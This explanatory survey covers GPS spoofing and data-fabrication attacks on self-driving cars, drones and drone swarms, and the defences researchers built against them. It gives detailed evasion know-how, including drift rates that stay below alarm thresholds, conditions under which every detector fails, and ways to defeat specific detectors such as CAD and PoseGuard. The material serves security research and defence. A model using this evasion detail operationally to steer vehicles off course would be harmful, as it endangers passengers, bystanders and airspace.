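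A recording also fixes the car's path in advance, so it can't show how the car would respond to the attack. To account for this, the researchers recalculated the sensor data of the Sunnyvale recording to reflect the steering, which lowered the success rates only slightly, to 97.0% and 93.9%. They also ran the complete Apollo software in a driving simulator, where the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. They did not spoof a real self-driving car, because of the cost and the legal restrictions on transmitting false GPS signals.

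Shen and colleagues tested only one filter built for self-driving cars. Two others, designed for robots in general, were at times wrong by 1 to 2 m even without an attack, and random false positions defeated them in most attempts, so their results are weak evidence about commercial cars. Shen and colleagues say they don't know whether companies such as Waymo and GM are vulnerable, because those companies don't publish their filters. Other kinds of filter and outlier test might resist the attack better. GPS spoofing is well documented. The study cites a demonstration on Tesla cars and an investigation that counted 9,883 spoofing events in Russia since 2016, which affected 1,311 civilian ships. But a ship with a false position is a much simpler case than a car whose filter also receives laser readings.

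### Newer attacks on the same kind of filter

The 2020 analysis found no significant link between the car's motion and the take-over effect. *The Ghost Navigator*, a study by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, disputes this. It reports that attacks on turning cars triggered a take-over in 16.7% of cases, and that acceleration and high-speed cruising also raise the risk. The study attributes this to the filter's prediction step, where acceleration and turning change how an error in one part of the state estimate, such as orientation, carries over into another, such as speed. This affects the weight the filter gives to GPS.

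Zhang and colleagues built an attack that waits for these movements. It succeeded in 82% of attempts to send the car off the road and 73.5% of attempts to send it into the oncoming lane, compared with 59.5% and 45.5% for FusionRipper. FusionRipper did much worse here than in its original study, so success rates evidently depend a lot on the recordings, the settings and the time allowed. The newer attack's timing was also more predictable. It took an average of 16.6 seconds to push a car off the road, with a spread of 3.6 seconds, while FusionRipper took 20.2 seconds, with a spread of 12.3.

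Zhang and colleagues say their attack doesn't need a second car to follow the victim in real time, although the attacker still has to track the victim's speed and heading. They also report tests on real vehicles, which the 2020 study lacked. They write that Apollo used this fusion filter for years, from version 2.0 to version 10.0. Baidu may have changed the filter's settings in that time, but outsiders could not easily tell because Baidu released the program without source code.

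Liu and Wang (2025), in *Anomaly Detection and Secure Position Estimation*, describe another attack that passes the usual outlier test and makes a car leave the road, so the risk is not limited to FusionRipper's strategy.

An attack on the laser system can have a milder outcome. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) tested physical interference with the objects that a laser scanner uses to find the car's position. The position error reached 0.28 m at one point on the route and 0.5 m at another. After the car left the affected area, GPS gradually brought its path back to normal because the filter still accepted GPS data.

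### Warning signs that a slow attack avoids

Many defences look for a disagreement between GPS and the other sensors. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) compares a single false jump of 10 m with ten steps of 1 m each. Both produce the same final error, but traditional checks have trouble detecting the gradual version. With the variances from the worked example, the single jump would score 100. Each small step would score 1 and pass, if the estimate had caught up with the previous step.

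A stricter threshold would catch smaller steps, but it would also cause false alarms. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes tests that combined the GPS and motion sensors of three phones in a Kalman filter. The gap between prediction and reading reliably crossed the alarm threshold during strong spoofing. It also widened without any attack when the signal was weak or bounced off nearby surfaces, as happens in cities.

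A detector can instead follow the disagreement over time. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) compares how far the car has moved according to GPS and according to its onboard motion data. A neural network then checks whether the gap widens over a series of readings, even if each reading is plausible on its own. Because the comparison does not use the fused position, an error in that position cannot make the GPS data look correct.

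Aldeen and colleagues compare manoeuvres instead of distances. They trained a vision-language model, which processes images together with text, to determine from a front camera and motion data whether the car is turning, stopping or driving straight on. The detector raises an alarm if the GPS data indicates a different manoeuvre. On recordings from public roads in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, with false GPS data added, it achieved an F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, of 94% to 95%. However, the researchers exclude slow drift from the method's scope. If a car gradually slides out of its lane on a straight road, both GPS and the camera show it driving straight on, so this defence is not aimed at an attack like FusionRipper.

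### Checking the estimate against the lane

In 2020, Shen and colleagues suggested a more direct safeguard, using the camera that many ordinary cars already have for recognizing lane markings. It can show whether the car is leaving its lane, regardless of what the filter computes. Self-driving systems had made little use of this information, perhaps because it gives the car's position only within the lane, not on the map.

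Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) turned the suggestion into a working defence called LD³ in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*. LD³ calculates the car's distance from the lane centre twice, once from the filter and the map and once from the camera. It subtracts an allowance for normal disagreement from the difference and adds the result to a running total, which cannot fall below zero. If the total crosses a threshold, the software stops the car in its lane.

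The camera provides independent evidence because the filter doesn't use lane markings directly, and the researchers found that the laser system hardly relies on them either. A false GPS signal can therefore corrupt the filter's position estimate without affecting the camera's view of the lane. The steering also makes the attack easier to detect, since the car moves to one side while the estimate moves to the other.

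On 562 recorded driving segments with simulated attacks, LD³ detected every attack and raised no false alarms. Without it, over 98% of the attacks succeeded. When LD³ detected an attack, the position error averaged less than 0.5 m, too small for the car to touch the lane line. The researchers picked the alarm settings that worked best on these same recordings, which makes the perfect score less impressive. LD³ also made no mistakes on a separate night-time drive of about 25 km, which they divided into 98 segments and tested with and without an attack.

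A check taken from research on drones and small robots did far worse. It predicts a vehicle's movement from its control commands and compares that prediction with GPS. For cars it was only slightly better than guessing, because tyre grip, curves and high speeds make their motion hard to predict. On one recording, the prediction was off by more than 1 m within a second, an error large enough to hide a lane departure.

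Even after the software detects the attack, a car travelling at 60 miles an hour needs more than 50 m to stop, and it can leave its lane while braking if it continues to steer by the corrupted estimate. On one motorway recording, this happened in more than three quarters of the attacks that the software had correctly detected. LD³ therefore steers by a combination of the filter and the camera until the car has stopped. It gives less weight to whichever source has recently shown the larger deviations from the lane centre, assuming that this source is under attack. With this rule, the car stopped inside its lane in every recorded case.

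The defence also worked in a simulator and on a car-sized test vehicle in a parking lot. At about 9 miles an hour, the vehicle strayed up to 2.59 m without the defence, and someone had to stop it by remote control. With LD³ it strayed at most about 0.36 m. This test provides little evidence about the camera's performance. The researchers took the lane positions from the map and the uncorrupted localization data because the vehicle's software could not convert its camera images into the required format.

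LD³ needs visible lane markings and switches itself off where the map shows none, such as at intersections. This gap may matter less than it seems, because attackers cannot choose when the filter enters a period of low confidence, and the car reached the attacker's goal on a stretch without markings in only 15 of 1,813 recorded attacks. The researchers did not test a simultaneous attack on GPS and the camera, which they consider very difficult to coordinate.

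An attacker who knew all the alarm settings could also stay just below them. Shen, Luo and colleagues calculate that such an attacker could move the car by 0.7 m without an alarm, leaving it just about to touch the lane line. If the attack coincided with a rare camera error, the car could move by up to 1.14 m without an alarm on the local roads they studied. That is less than the 1.3 m they set as the attacker's goal on those roads, but more than the 0.9 m that would take a car off the narrower local roads assumed in the 2020 study.

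Stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous and lets the attacker disable the car. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, try to avoid stopping by using the camera and a high-precision map to correct the position after an alarm. They tested the method in a simulator and on a public dataset. *Drift with Devil* had already pointed out that combining the camera with the other sensors is another form of fusion, so a false signal could take over the corrected estimate as well.

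## Drones led off course without an alarm

In the attacks on self-driving cars, the filter received accurate laser readings and rejected them. Many small drones rely on GPS for position and have no comparable second source, because their motion sensors measure only acceleration and rotation. If someone slowly shifts the reported GPS position, the controller steers the drone until the false readings match the planned route. These corrections push the drone off course while keeping its readings normal.

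### How steering hides a false position

Suppose a drone has to hover over a marked point. Its GPS receiver delivers five readings a second, and an attacker adds another centimetre of false westward offset with each reading.

1. *Sensing.* The drone is exactly over the point, but GPS puts it 1 cm to the west.
2. *Estimating.* The Kalman filter moves its position estimate slightly west.
3. *Steering.* The controller tilts the drone eastward to bring the estimate back over the point.
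4. *Sensing again.* The drone is now about 1 cm too far east, which cancels the false offset, so GPS shows it over the point. The attacker then adds the next centimetre.

After 200 seconds and 1,000 readings, the drone is about 10 m east of the point, but GPS still shows it hovering in place. In the recurrence e(t+1) = g·e(t) + b, the new error b is 1 cm per reading. The loop gain g is 1 because the drone has no accurate position reading that could reduce the existing error. The motion sensors register changes in speed, so the slight push that starts the drift leaves a trace, but moving at a steady 5 cm per second produces the same readings as standing still.

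*Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues, 2026) traces this cycle through ArduPilot, open-source flight software that runs on over a million vehicles. In ArduPilot's version for multicopters, one controller turns the difference between the target and estimated positions into a target speed, and the next turns the error in speed into a target acceleration. Further controllers convert this into tilt, rotation and motor power. If an attacker adds an offset a(t) to a GPS reading, the filter's update shifts the estimate by K(t)·a(t), where K(t) is the Kalman gain. The controllers then treat the shift as an ordinary position error. Konapalli and colleagues conclude from the equations that a slowly changing offset can bias the estimate while staying below the alarm thresholds. They give no success rates.

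ArduPilot has a built-in alarm. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (Erba, Castellanos and colleagues, 2024) reports that the drone switches to landing if the gap between readings and predictions exceeds a threshold for more than one second. In the hovering example, the gap stays tiny because the estimate and the drone both follow the false signal. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, Park and Yoo (2026) ran ArduPilot in simulation with false drifts of 2 to 20 cm per second, and the alarm never went off.

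### The stealth theorem

Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2024), in *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, prove that under certain conditions no detector would help much. Their theorem applies when the closed loop formed by a drone, its state estimator and its controller is *incrementally exponentially stable*. An attacker who controls only the GPS readings can then move the drone any distance off course, while every possible detector does almost no better than chance.

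Incremental exponential stability means that two flights with different starts converge. Let X(t) and X′(t) be the full states of two flights, including the drone's motion, the estimate and the controller's memory. Both flights have the same waypoints, disturbances and sensor noise. The loop is stable in this sense if there are constants κ and λ, both above 1, such that

‖X(t) − X′(t)‖ ≤ κ · ‖X(0) − X′(0)‖ · λ^(−t)

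The double bars denote the size of a difference. If κ is 2 and λ is 1.1, a starting difference of 1 shrinks to at most 0.017 after 50 steps.

To measure stealth, Khazraei and colleagues compare how often a detector raises an alarm with and without an attack. An attack is *ε-stealthy* if, for every detector and at every moment,

P(alarm during attack) − P(alarm without attack) ≤ ε

A detector that ignores the data and raises alarms at random scores 0. If ε is 0.01, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the attack at most 6% of the time. The theorem is that if the loop is stable, then for any distance α, some ε-stealthy attack on the GPS readings eventually moves the drone at least α from where it would otherwise have been.

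The proof compares the real drone with an imaginary one. The attacker subtracts C·t from the real drone's position readings, where C is a constant velocity and t is the time since the attack began. The false readings exactly match those of an imaginary drone that flies at the real drone's velocity minus C. In the model, a drone's acceleration depends on its tilt and thrust, not on its position or speed, so the imaginary drone obeys the same equations as a real one. It differs from an unattacked drone only in its starting velocity, and stability makes that difference die out. To a detector, the data therefore looks like it came from a drone that was pushed slightly and then flew its normal route, while the real drone moves away from the imaginary one at velocity C.

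Stability helps the attacker because it erases the effects of the nudge. An unstable loop would amplify those effects until they became visible, but engineers can't give up stability because a quadcopter needs constant correction to stay in the air.

The proof also shows that a detector can collect only limited evidence, because the statistical difference between the attacked and the normal data stays below a bound D however long the flight lasts. D is proportional to the square of the drift speed, and the corresponding ε is √(1 − e^(−D)). (The paper prints the formula without the second minus sign, which would give the square root of a negative number.) If D is 0.01, ε is about 0.10. A drift one tenth as fast lowers D to 0.0001 and ε to 0.01, but takes ten times as long to cover the same distance.

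"Any distance" therefore holds only with unlimited flying time. At a drift of 5 cm per second, a 20-minute flight ends 60 m off course. The theorem also does not identify which drift speeds are stealthy for a particular drone, because that depends on constants that Khazraei and colleagues do not calculate for a real drone.

In a simulation, a quadcopter flew a square route with sides of 100 m. A false drift of 0.05 m per second left it 10 m from its intended endpoint, while its own estimate showed it on the planned route. Over 5,000 runs, two common detectors raised alarms about as often with the attack as without it. One scored current deviations, as in the outlier test for cars, and the other added up small deviations over time.

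Park and Yoo got a different result with a detector they built for the purpose. It analysed the recorded gaps between readings and predictions and caught all 20 simulated attacks at each drift speed they tried, including 2 cm per second. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack. Either 2 cm per second is too fast to be stealthy on ArduPilot, or one of the theorem's assumptions fails there. The alarm would not give the drone its true position, so the drone could still land automatically in the wrong place.

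### What the proof assumes

The attacker must be able to alter the GPS reading smoothly. A malicious program between the receiver and the filter only has to add a number to each true reading, but a radio transmitter has to supply the entire position. If a gust pushes the drone sideways, the transmitted position must move sideways too, or it will no longer fit the motion data. Khazraei and colleagues call their attack "black-box" because it requires no knowledge of the drone's software, but an attacker who uses radio still has to know where the drone is. *Drones in Distress* (2019) also states that covert spoofing requires accurate tracking of the drone, along with carefully chosen signal power. Erba and colleagues cite experiments in which taking control of a drone by spoofing was difficult and required changing the signal in real time.

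If an attacker manages this, ordinary checks may not be strict enough to detect it. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) reports that most defences for single drones ignore offsets of up to 10 m because offsets that small look like normal GPS error.

The proof also simplifies the physics. It assumes that GPS gives only position, but real receivers also report speed. If an attacker falsified only the position, the readings would conflict, because the drone would appear to stand still while its reported speed was 5 cm per second. The proof still works if the attacker falsifies both. It also ignores air resistance, which in still air would make a drifting drone tilt slightly more than a hovering one. But a faint breeze has the same effect, and the simulated attack went undetected even though the simulation included drag.

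A more important assumption is that the drone has only GPS and motion sensors. The proof fails if the drone also has a camera that recognizes known landmarks, because the camera measures the real drone's position rather than the imaginary one's. In the hovering example, the camera and GPS disagree by 1 m after 20 seconds and by 10 m after 200 seconds, so the evidence available to a detector grows with time instead of staying below D. A camera that only tracks movement across the ground is less useful, because its errors accumulate and a slow attack can look like accumulated error.

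*NGPS* (2026), a system that compares images from a drone's downward camera with satellite pictures, works at heights of about 60 to 150 m. It has to handle differences in scale and viewing angle, scenery that has changed since the satellite picture was taken, and limited computing power on board. To reduce computation, it uses the drone's estimated speed to predict which part of the satellite picture to search, which reduced failed matches by 32% at 4 m per second. NGPS does not use GPS. If a drone that did use GPS predicted the search area in the same way, a false signal could influence which area the software searches, and the camera would no longer provide fully independent evidence of the drone's position. Landmark cameras are also of little use in fog, in smoke or at night.

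Even a working reference has errors, and an attacker can hide behind them. Park and Yoo calculate the slowest false drift that a simple detector can catch when the reference itself drifts at a speed γ:

v = 2γ / (1 − s/T)

T is the length of the flight and s is the time the attack starts. The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which both drifts point the same way. The detector has to tolerate the reference's normal drift, and the attack must cancel that drift before any disagreement shows. In simulations where the attack started a quarter of the way into the flight, the measured limit was about 2.66γ + 1.3 cm per second, because of added noise. If the reference drifts at 1 cm per second, the detector catches false drifts above roughly 4 cm per second. If it drifts at 2 cm per second, the limit rises to about 6.6 cm per second, and the attack that Khazraei and colleagues simulated would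 go unnoticed. A detector that looks for when the trend changes does better, unless the attack and the reference's drift begin together.

### An attack that learns how the estimator reacts

The attack in the theorem uses no knowledge of the estimator. In *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature*, Kim, Narendran and colleagues examined what an attacker gains by acquiring such knowledge. Engineers have to analyse and certify a state estimator, so they want its output to change gradually and predictably with its input. A neural network can learn to imitate such a function from examples.

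The REQUIEM system trains two kinds of network. A *surrogate* learns to imitate the estimator from recorded inputs and outputs, without access to its code. A *spoofer* is then trained against the surrogate to produce false readings that keep the gap between reading and prediction small. In one version of the attack, called No Correction, the false readings match the prediction so closely that the estimator never corrects its accumulated errors. The other version, Direction Bias, allows a somewhat larger gap to push the drone in a chosen direction.

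The researchers trained the networks on 20 simulated flights with PX4, another open-source autopilot, and attacked three kinds of mission ten times each. PX4's default check never raised an alarm, even during a simple attack that shifted the GPS position by a constant one metre, so evading that check means little. The researchers therefore added a stricter check, which accepted only gaps within the middle 95% of those seen in normal flight. The table shows how far the drone strayed before this check raised an alarm, or in the whole mission if it never did.

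| Mission | Direction Bias | No Correction | Slowly shifted position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying in circles | 23.8 m, no alarm | 77.1 m before an alarm | 0.11 m before an alarm |
| Flying a triangle | 11.1 m, no alarm | 3.6 m, no alarm | 0.09 m before an alarm |
| Hovering | 9.5 m before an alarm | 17.7 m before an alarm | Alarm at the start |

The researchers shifted either the position or the speed that GPS reported, not both, so their slow attacks probably contained the contradiction described above. That would explain why the last column seems to contradict the theorem, which describes exactly this kind of slow drift. The strict check would also raise false alarms in normal flight, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a usable version would need looser limits.

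REQUIEM is stealthy in a narrower sense than the theorem, which covers every possible detector. Both checks look for gaps that are too large, and the No Correction attack works by making the gaps small. Real sensors always produce some noise, so a detector that looked for suspiciously good agreement might catch the attack.

The attacked drone moved against a steady wind of 4 m per second, although Kim and colleagues had expected the wind to carry it along. They explain that the controller had already adjusted to the wind during take-off, and that it overcorrected when the attack suppressed the readings that would have shown the resulting movement.

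The team also attacked a real quadcopter indoors. A motion-capture system replaced GPS, and the attack program ran inside the drone's own software. The drone strayed by about 1 m and came so close to the safety net that the researchers had to cut its motors. This shows that the method can work on real hardware, but over a very short distance. A test against SAVIOR, a more advanced detector, is weaker evidence because the available version was written for a discontinued drone and raised alarms even during normal take-off.

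REQUIEM also works only if the attacker can already read and change data inside the drone. Kim and colleagues suggest defending against such an attacker by protecting the messages between software components and adding sensors that measure the same thing in different ways. Their study excludes radio spoofing and cameras.

### Interference over the Baltic

Reports of real attacks often confuse spoofing with *jamming*. Jamming drowns out satellite signals with noise, so the receiver cannot compute a position, but it can report the loss. A spoofed receiver computes a false position and may appear to work normally.

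Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026) describes a series of incidents with Ukrainian long-range drones. One hit an oil depot in Latvia on May 7, 2026, and a Romanian fighter jet shot another down over Estonia on May 19. Lithuania counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters in the region in May, up from three at the start of 2025. Ukraine's foreign minister said Ukrainian investigations had proved that Russian electronic warfare deliberately diverted the drones. Russia denies steering them. Defense News cites no flight logs, so it is hard to tell what happened to any particular drone's navigation.

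*Paaiškino, kaip rusai dronus nukreipia į Baltijos šalis* (Lrytas, 2026), based on reporting by The Telegraph, describes an attack that combines both methods. A powerful transmitter in Kaliningrad first jams the drone's receiver, which then starts searching for a signal. The transmitter supplies a false one that places the drone much deeper inside Russia than it is, so the drone turns west towards NATO airspace. The loss of the signal and the sudden change of position are both detectable, so this is not the silent attack of the theorem. The attack works if the drone has no better source of position to fall back on.

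In other cases even the cause is uncertain. Verkkouutiset's *Itämerellä raskasta GPS-häirintää droonitapauksen aikana* reported heavy GPS interference over the Gulf of Finland on the day two stray drones came down near Kouvola, Finland, but the authorities were still investigating. A slow attack that triggered no alarm would be even harder to document, because an observer could mistake it for a navigation fault.

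The interference has also become common for crewed aircraft. Spoofing cases in the Baltic region rose from 17,243 in 2024 to 59,447 in 2025, according to figures from the aviation consultancy SkAI Data Services cited in Gazeta's *A guerra invisível que está confundindo sinais de GPS*. In one case, a British military aircraft over Estonia suddenly appeared to be 300 km away in Russia. Its pilots switched to an older navigation system, which a drone can do only if its makers built one in.

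Ukraine is now adding such alternatives. According to Defense News, newer long-range drones carry antennas that filter out spoofing signals, as well as cameras and inertial navigation, which computes position from motion sensors. Other drones receive commands through an optical fibre that unrolls in flight, so radio interference cannot affect the commands. Mediafax's *Rusia a găsit o modalitate de a direcționa dronele către Europa* gives their range as almost 20 km, and the rising price of the cable limits Ukraine's use of them. The same report mentions drones that recognize terrain with video cameras and can strike targets almost 500 km from their operators.

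These measures don't all protect against the same attack. Inertial navigation can hold a course for a while after jamming cuts off the satellite signal. But if it takes over only when the signal disappears, it doesn't protect against slow spoofing, because the drone keeps receiving a signal that appears good.

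## Vehicles and drones that act on each other's reports

A car's laser scanner cannot see through a parked lorry, and it picks up little detail on distant objects. In *collaborative perception*, nearby vehicles fill these gaps by sharing sensor data or detected objects. The receiving car then brakes or steers partly because of things it cannot check for itself. A false report can make it brake for a vehicle that isn't there, and the cars behind then have to react to a real slowdown, which their own sensors measure correctly.

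### What vehicles share, and what a signature proves

Perception software starts with a point cloud, the set of points where the scanner's laser pulses hit something. A neural network turns this into a *feature map*, a grid of numbers that describes what the network has found at each place on the road. The software uses this grid to compute *bounding boxes*, which mark the position, size and orientation of each detected car or pedestrian.

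Vehicles can share the result of any stage. In *early fusion* they exchange raw point clouds, which keeps the most information but takes a lot of bandwidth. In *late fusion* they exchange only bounding boxes, so the messages are small but much of the detail is gone. *Intermediate fusion*, the exchange of feature maps, is a compromise between the two and dominates current research. One equation covers all three:

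y = g(f(V), f(A), f(X₁), …, f(Xₙ))

V is the receiving car's own sensor data, A is the attacker's, and X₁ to Xₙ come from other cars. The function f processes data before sharing, g merges the data and handles all later steps, and y is the list of objects the car acts on. The attacker adds false data δ, sending f(A) + δ instead of f(A).

Standards for vehicle communication let a receiver check that a message comes from a registered participant and that nobody changed it on the way. Neither check shows whether the car is actually at the reported position. Someone who controls a participating car can change the position before the software signs the message, and the signature will still be valid. Secure hardware could certify that the perception software ran unaltered, but it needs special chips and adds delay. It also wouldn't help if the sender itself were deceived, as when a car under GPS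 spoofing runs its normal software and signs a wrong position.

Identity checks limit how many identities an attacker can use. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) describes *Sybil attacks*, in which one vehicle transmits under many invented identities, for example to make nearby cars detect a traffic jam that doesn't exist. In one variant, the attacker copies genuine messages and rebroadcasts them under forged identities, so the invented cars appear to move like real ones. Issuing only one identity per car makes this harder, but false reports from a single car can be enough to mislead others.

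### Cars that appear and disappear

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, tested what one dishonest participant could do. Their simulated scenes contained three to five connected cars, including an attacker and a victim. In 300 scenes the attacker tried to make a non-existent car appear within 30 m of the victim, and in another 300 it tried to make a real one disappear. The last column shows how often the researchers' own defence detected the attack.

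| What the cars share | Fake car appears | Real car disappears | Defence detects fake car / missing car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw point clouds | 86.0% | 87.3% | 83.8% / 81.2% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% | 83.4% / 83.6% |
| Bounding boxes | 98.7% | 0.3% | 80.8% / no figure |

When cars share bounding boxes, an attacker can easily add an entry to the victim's list of objects but cannot delete one that an honest car has supplied. When they share point clouds or feature maps, the victim's software merges the data before looking for objects, so false data can mask honest data about the same spot.

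The success rates are based on a lenient criterion, since a fake car counted as a success if any detected box overlapped the intended location at all. The attack on feature maps also requires the attacker to know the perception model, which is a reasonable assumption if all participants run the same one.

The researchers then drove three real cars with laser scanners around MCity, a mock town for testing vehicles, and emulated attacks on the recorded data. In one scene, the victim was turning right while the attacker's car stood on another road. When the cars shared point clouds, a fake moving vehicle appeared in 76% of the frames over five seconds, and Baidu's Apollo software stopped for it. In another scene, the victim was pulling out of a parking place, and the attack hid a car approaching from behind for 45 frames. The car became visible only in the last five frames, which was too late,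 and Apollo reported a collision.

Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD) is a defence in which each car divides its surroundings into free, occupied and unknown areas and broadcasts this map. The receiving car merges the maps and compares them with the objects it has detected. If it has detected a car in an area that others see as free, that car is probably fake. If the maps show an occupied patch of road where it has detected nothing, it may have missed a real object. An attacker can also broadcast a false map, but the attack only works if it changes the victim's list of objects, and maps from honest cars can still contradict that list.

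CAD's headline result is a 91.5% detection rate for attacks with under 3% false alarms, but the breakdown in the table gives only 81% to 84%, which is the safer figure to rely on. When the researchers added timing errors between the cars, CAD found about 60% of false objects and 40% of missing ones at a false-alarm rate under 5%. These figures count ordinary perception mistakes along with attacks.

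At least one honest car must also be able to see the place in question. In the simulated scenes, honest maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 m of the victim, but each scene had several connected cars close together. On a road where few cars share data, there may be no honest car that can see the place. A majority vote among cars cannot replace an honest car's view, because the attacker can send false data only to the victim and honest data to everyone else.

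### Half a metre at a time

CAD ignores disagreements over areas smaller than about 2.7 m² to allow for normal errors. A fake car affects roughly 10 m², but if an attacker shifts a real car's 4 m long box half a metre sideways, the box covers only 2 m² of free road. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026), written three years later by two of CAD's designers and a new co-author, describes an attack on feature maps that exploits this gap by never moving a car's box more than 0.5 m in any frame.

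1. *Perception.* The attacker picks a real car near the victim, usually in the next lane, and sends feature maps that shift its detected position slightly towards the victim's lane.
2. *Tracking.* The victim's software links the positions from successive frames and estimates the car's speed and direction.
3. *Prediction.* It extends this motion about two seconds into the future.
4. *Planning.* If the predicted path comes too close to the victim's own, the victim brakes.

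Suppose the false shift grows from zero to 0.5 m in 0.3 seconds, or three frames. The car then appears to be moving sideways at 1.7 m per second and would cover 3.3 m in two seconds, about the width of a lane. In the experiments, shifts of up to 0.5 m led to a tracking error of about 1.4 m, which grew to roughly 3 to 5 m in the prediction step. The attacker doesn't need to know which prediction software the victim uses, because the error is already in the track the software receives.

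On simulated recordings, the attack brought the predicted path within 3 m of the victim in 19% to 50% of scenes, depending on the perception model and what the attacker knew. On recordings from real vehicles, it did so in 7% to 11% of scenes.

The researchers also ran a closed-loop simulation, in which the victim's braking changed its later sensor data. In 9 of 12 runs, the victim braked on a clear road, losing an average of 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second. In ten further runs, the researchers reversed the attack, making a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane appear to be outside it. In four of these, the victim braked late, with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision instead of 2.6. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left.

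These percentages come from very few runs. By a standard statistical estimate, the true rate could be from about 47% to 91% for the 9 out of 12 result, and from about 17% to 69% for the 4 out of 10 result. The simulation also had only two connected cars, the victim and the attacker, so no honest third car could contradict the false data. But it did not include traffic behind the victim, where sudden braking could cause further harm.

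Earlier defences detected at most about 13% of these gradual attacks. CAD missed them because the disputed areas were too small. Other defences compare entire feature maps, but the attack noticeably changes only about 50 of a map's roughly 140,000 cells. One of these defences gives each car a trust score, and the attack lowered the attacker's average score only from 0.509 to 0.494.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose a defence called PoseGuard, which checks only objects that could affect the car's next decision. If the merged data and the car's own sensors put such an object in different places, PoseGuard compares the feature maps from all cars only at that spot. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected 58% to 84% of the attacks on simulated recordings and 49% to 53% of the attacks on recordings from real vehicles. It also detected the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs.

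A 5% false alarm rate is high for software that handles ten frames a second. If errors were independent between frames, a false alarm would occur every two seconds on average, although PoseGuard's first two steps reduce how often the final check has to run. PoseGuard also does not specify what the car should do after an alarm. The car could ignore shared data wherever its own sensors are good enough, but it is difficult to decide this reliably, and cars share data because some objects are hidden from their own sensors.

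The full attack amplifies its false features to outweigh the honest cars, by a factor of two or three in the simulated data, and PoseGuard mainly detects this amplification. An attacker who knows this can leave the amplification out, which makes the attack harder to detect but less reliable. In single-frame tests without amplification, PoseGuard's detection rate fell to between 9% and 15%, and the attack moved the car accurately in 42% to 68% of cases, compared with 75% to 94% for the full attack.

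There is little public evidence of how many cars on the road in 2026 could be affected. 3GPP, which standardizes mobile networks, issued a standard for vehicle communication in 2017, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues report road trials in Germany, France, the United States and Japan. The 2026 study cites investment by companies such as Huawei, Bosch and Qualcomm as a sign that deployment is approaching. These trials and preparations don't show that production cars brake in response to one another's laser data. Both studies attacked academic models, and commercial systems may have defences that their makers haven't disclosed.

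### The drone that crashes is not the one under attack

Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman study drone swarms that depend even more heavily on shared reports, because the drones avoid collisions using GPS positions alone. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, each drone reads its sensors, broadcasts its position and speed, calculates its distance from the others and sets its own course. The course is the sum of three velocities: one towards the destination, one away from obstacles and drones that are too close, and one towards drones that are too far away, which keeps the swarm together.

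In the study's main example, five simulated drones are making a delivery, and an obstacle stands in the path of drone 5.

1. Without an attack, the avoidance velocity takes drone 5 safely round the obstacle.
2. The attacker spoofs the GPS of drone 4, which veers off course and broadcasts a false position.
3. Drone 5 computes a larger distance to drone 4, so the formation rule pulls it towards drone 4.
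4. This pull outweighs the avoidance velocity, and drone 5 flies into the obstacle.

A small disturbance can be enough to cause a crash, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose drone 5 is ten seconds from the obstacle and has to move 4 m sideways to clear it. The avoidance rule moves it sideways at 1 m per second, and the formation rule normally pulls it back at 0.4 m per second, so it ends up 6 m to the side. If the false position doubles the pull to 0.8 m per second, the drone moves only 2 m and crashes.

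Drone 5's estimate of its own position was correct, and the message it acted on came from a genuine member of the swarm, so encryption doesn't help against this. Byzantine agreement protocols don't help either. They protect a group against members that send different information to different recipients, but here all the drones received the same false position.

The example uses the Vicsek algorithm, which puts formation ahead of avoiding obstacles. The Olfati-Saber algorithm puts avoidance first, but this does not remove the problem, and the error could spread one drone further. In one simulated crash, a spoofed drone drew a second drone towards an obstacle, where the second drone stopped because others had boxed it in. A third drone then flew into the second.

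To find such weaknesses before a real mission, the researchers wrote two search tools that repeatedly simulate a planned flight with different attacks. If a drone passes an obstacle on the left without spoofing and on the right under the longest possible spoofing, some duration in between should steer it into the obstacle. One of the tools, SwarmFuzzBinary, finds that duration by repeatedly halving the range of durations.

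The researchers ran 100 missions for each combination of three swarm sizes and two false offsets, 5 m and 10 m. With the Vicsek algorithm, SwarmFuzzBinary found a weakness in 60.2% of missions on average, compared with 48.8% for the older tool, SwarmFuzzGraph. With the Olfati-Saber algorithm, SwarmFuzzBinary found one in 86.5%.

These figures give the share of simulated missions in which a tool found at least one attack that made another drone crash or get stuck, not an attacker's chances of success. The tool can repeat the same flight many times, while an attacker gets one attempt and has to know the route and the obstacle beforehand. In one set-up with five drones, a tool that chose drones and timings at random succeeded in 8% of missions, compared with 49% for SwarmFuzzGraph. A mission in which a tool finds no weakness may still be unsafe. SwarmFuzzGraph found no weaknesses in the Olfati-Saber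 algorithm, but results from the newer tool showed that this was due to SwarmFuzzGraph's search method.

Crowding made the swarms more vulnerable. With the Vicsek algorithm and an offset of 5 m, SwarmFuzzBinary found weaknesses in 28% of missions with five drones and 83% of those with fifteen. All the swarms started within the same 50 m range, so the larger ones were denser and had less room to correct a mistake.

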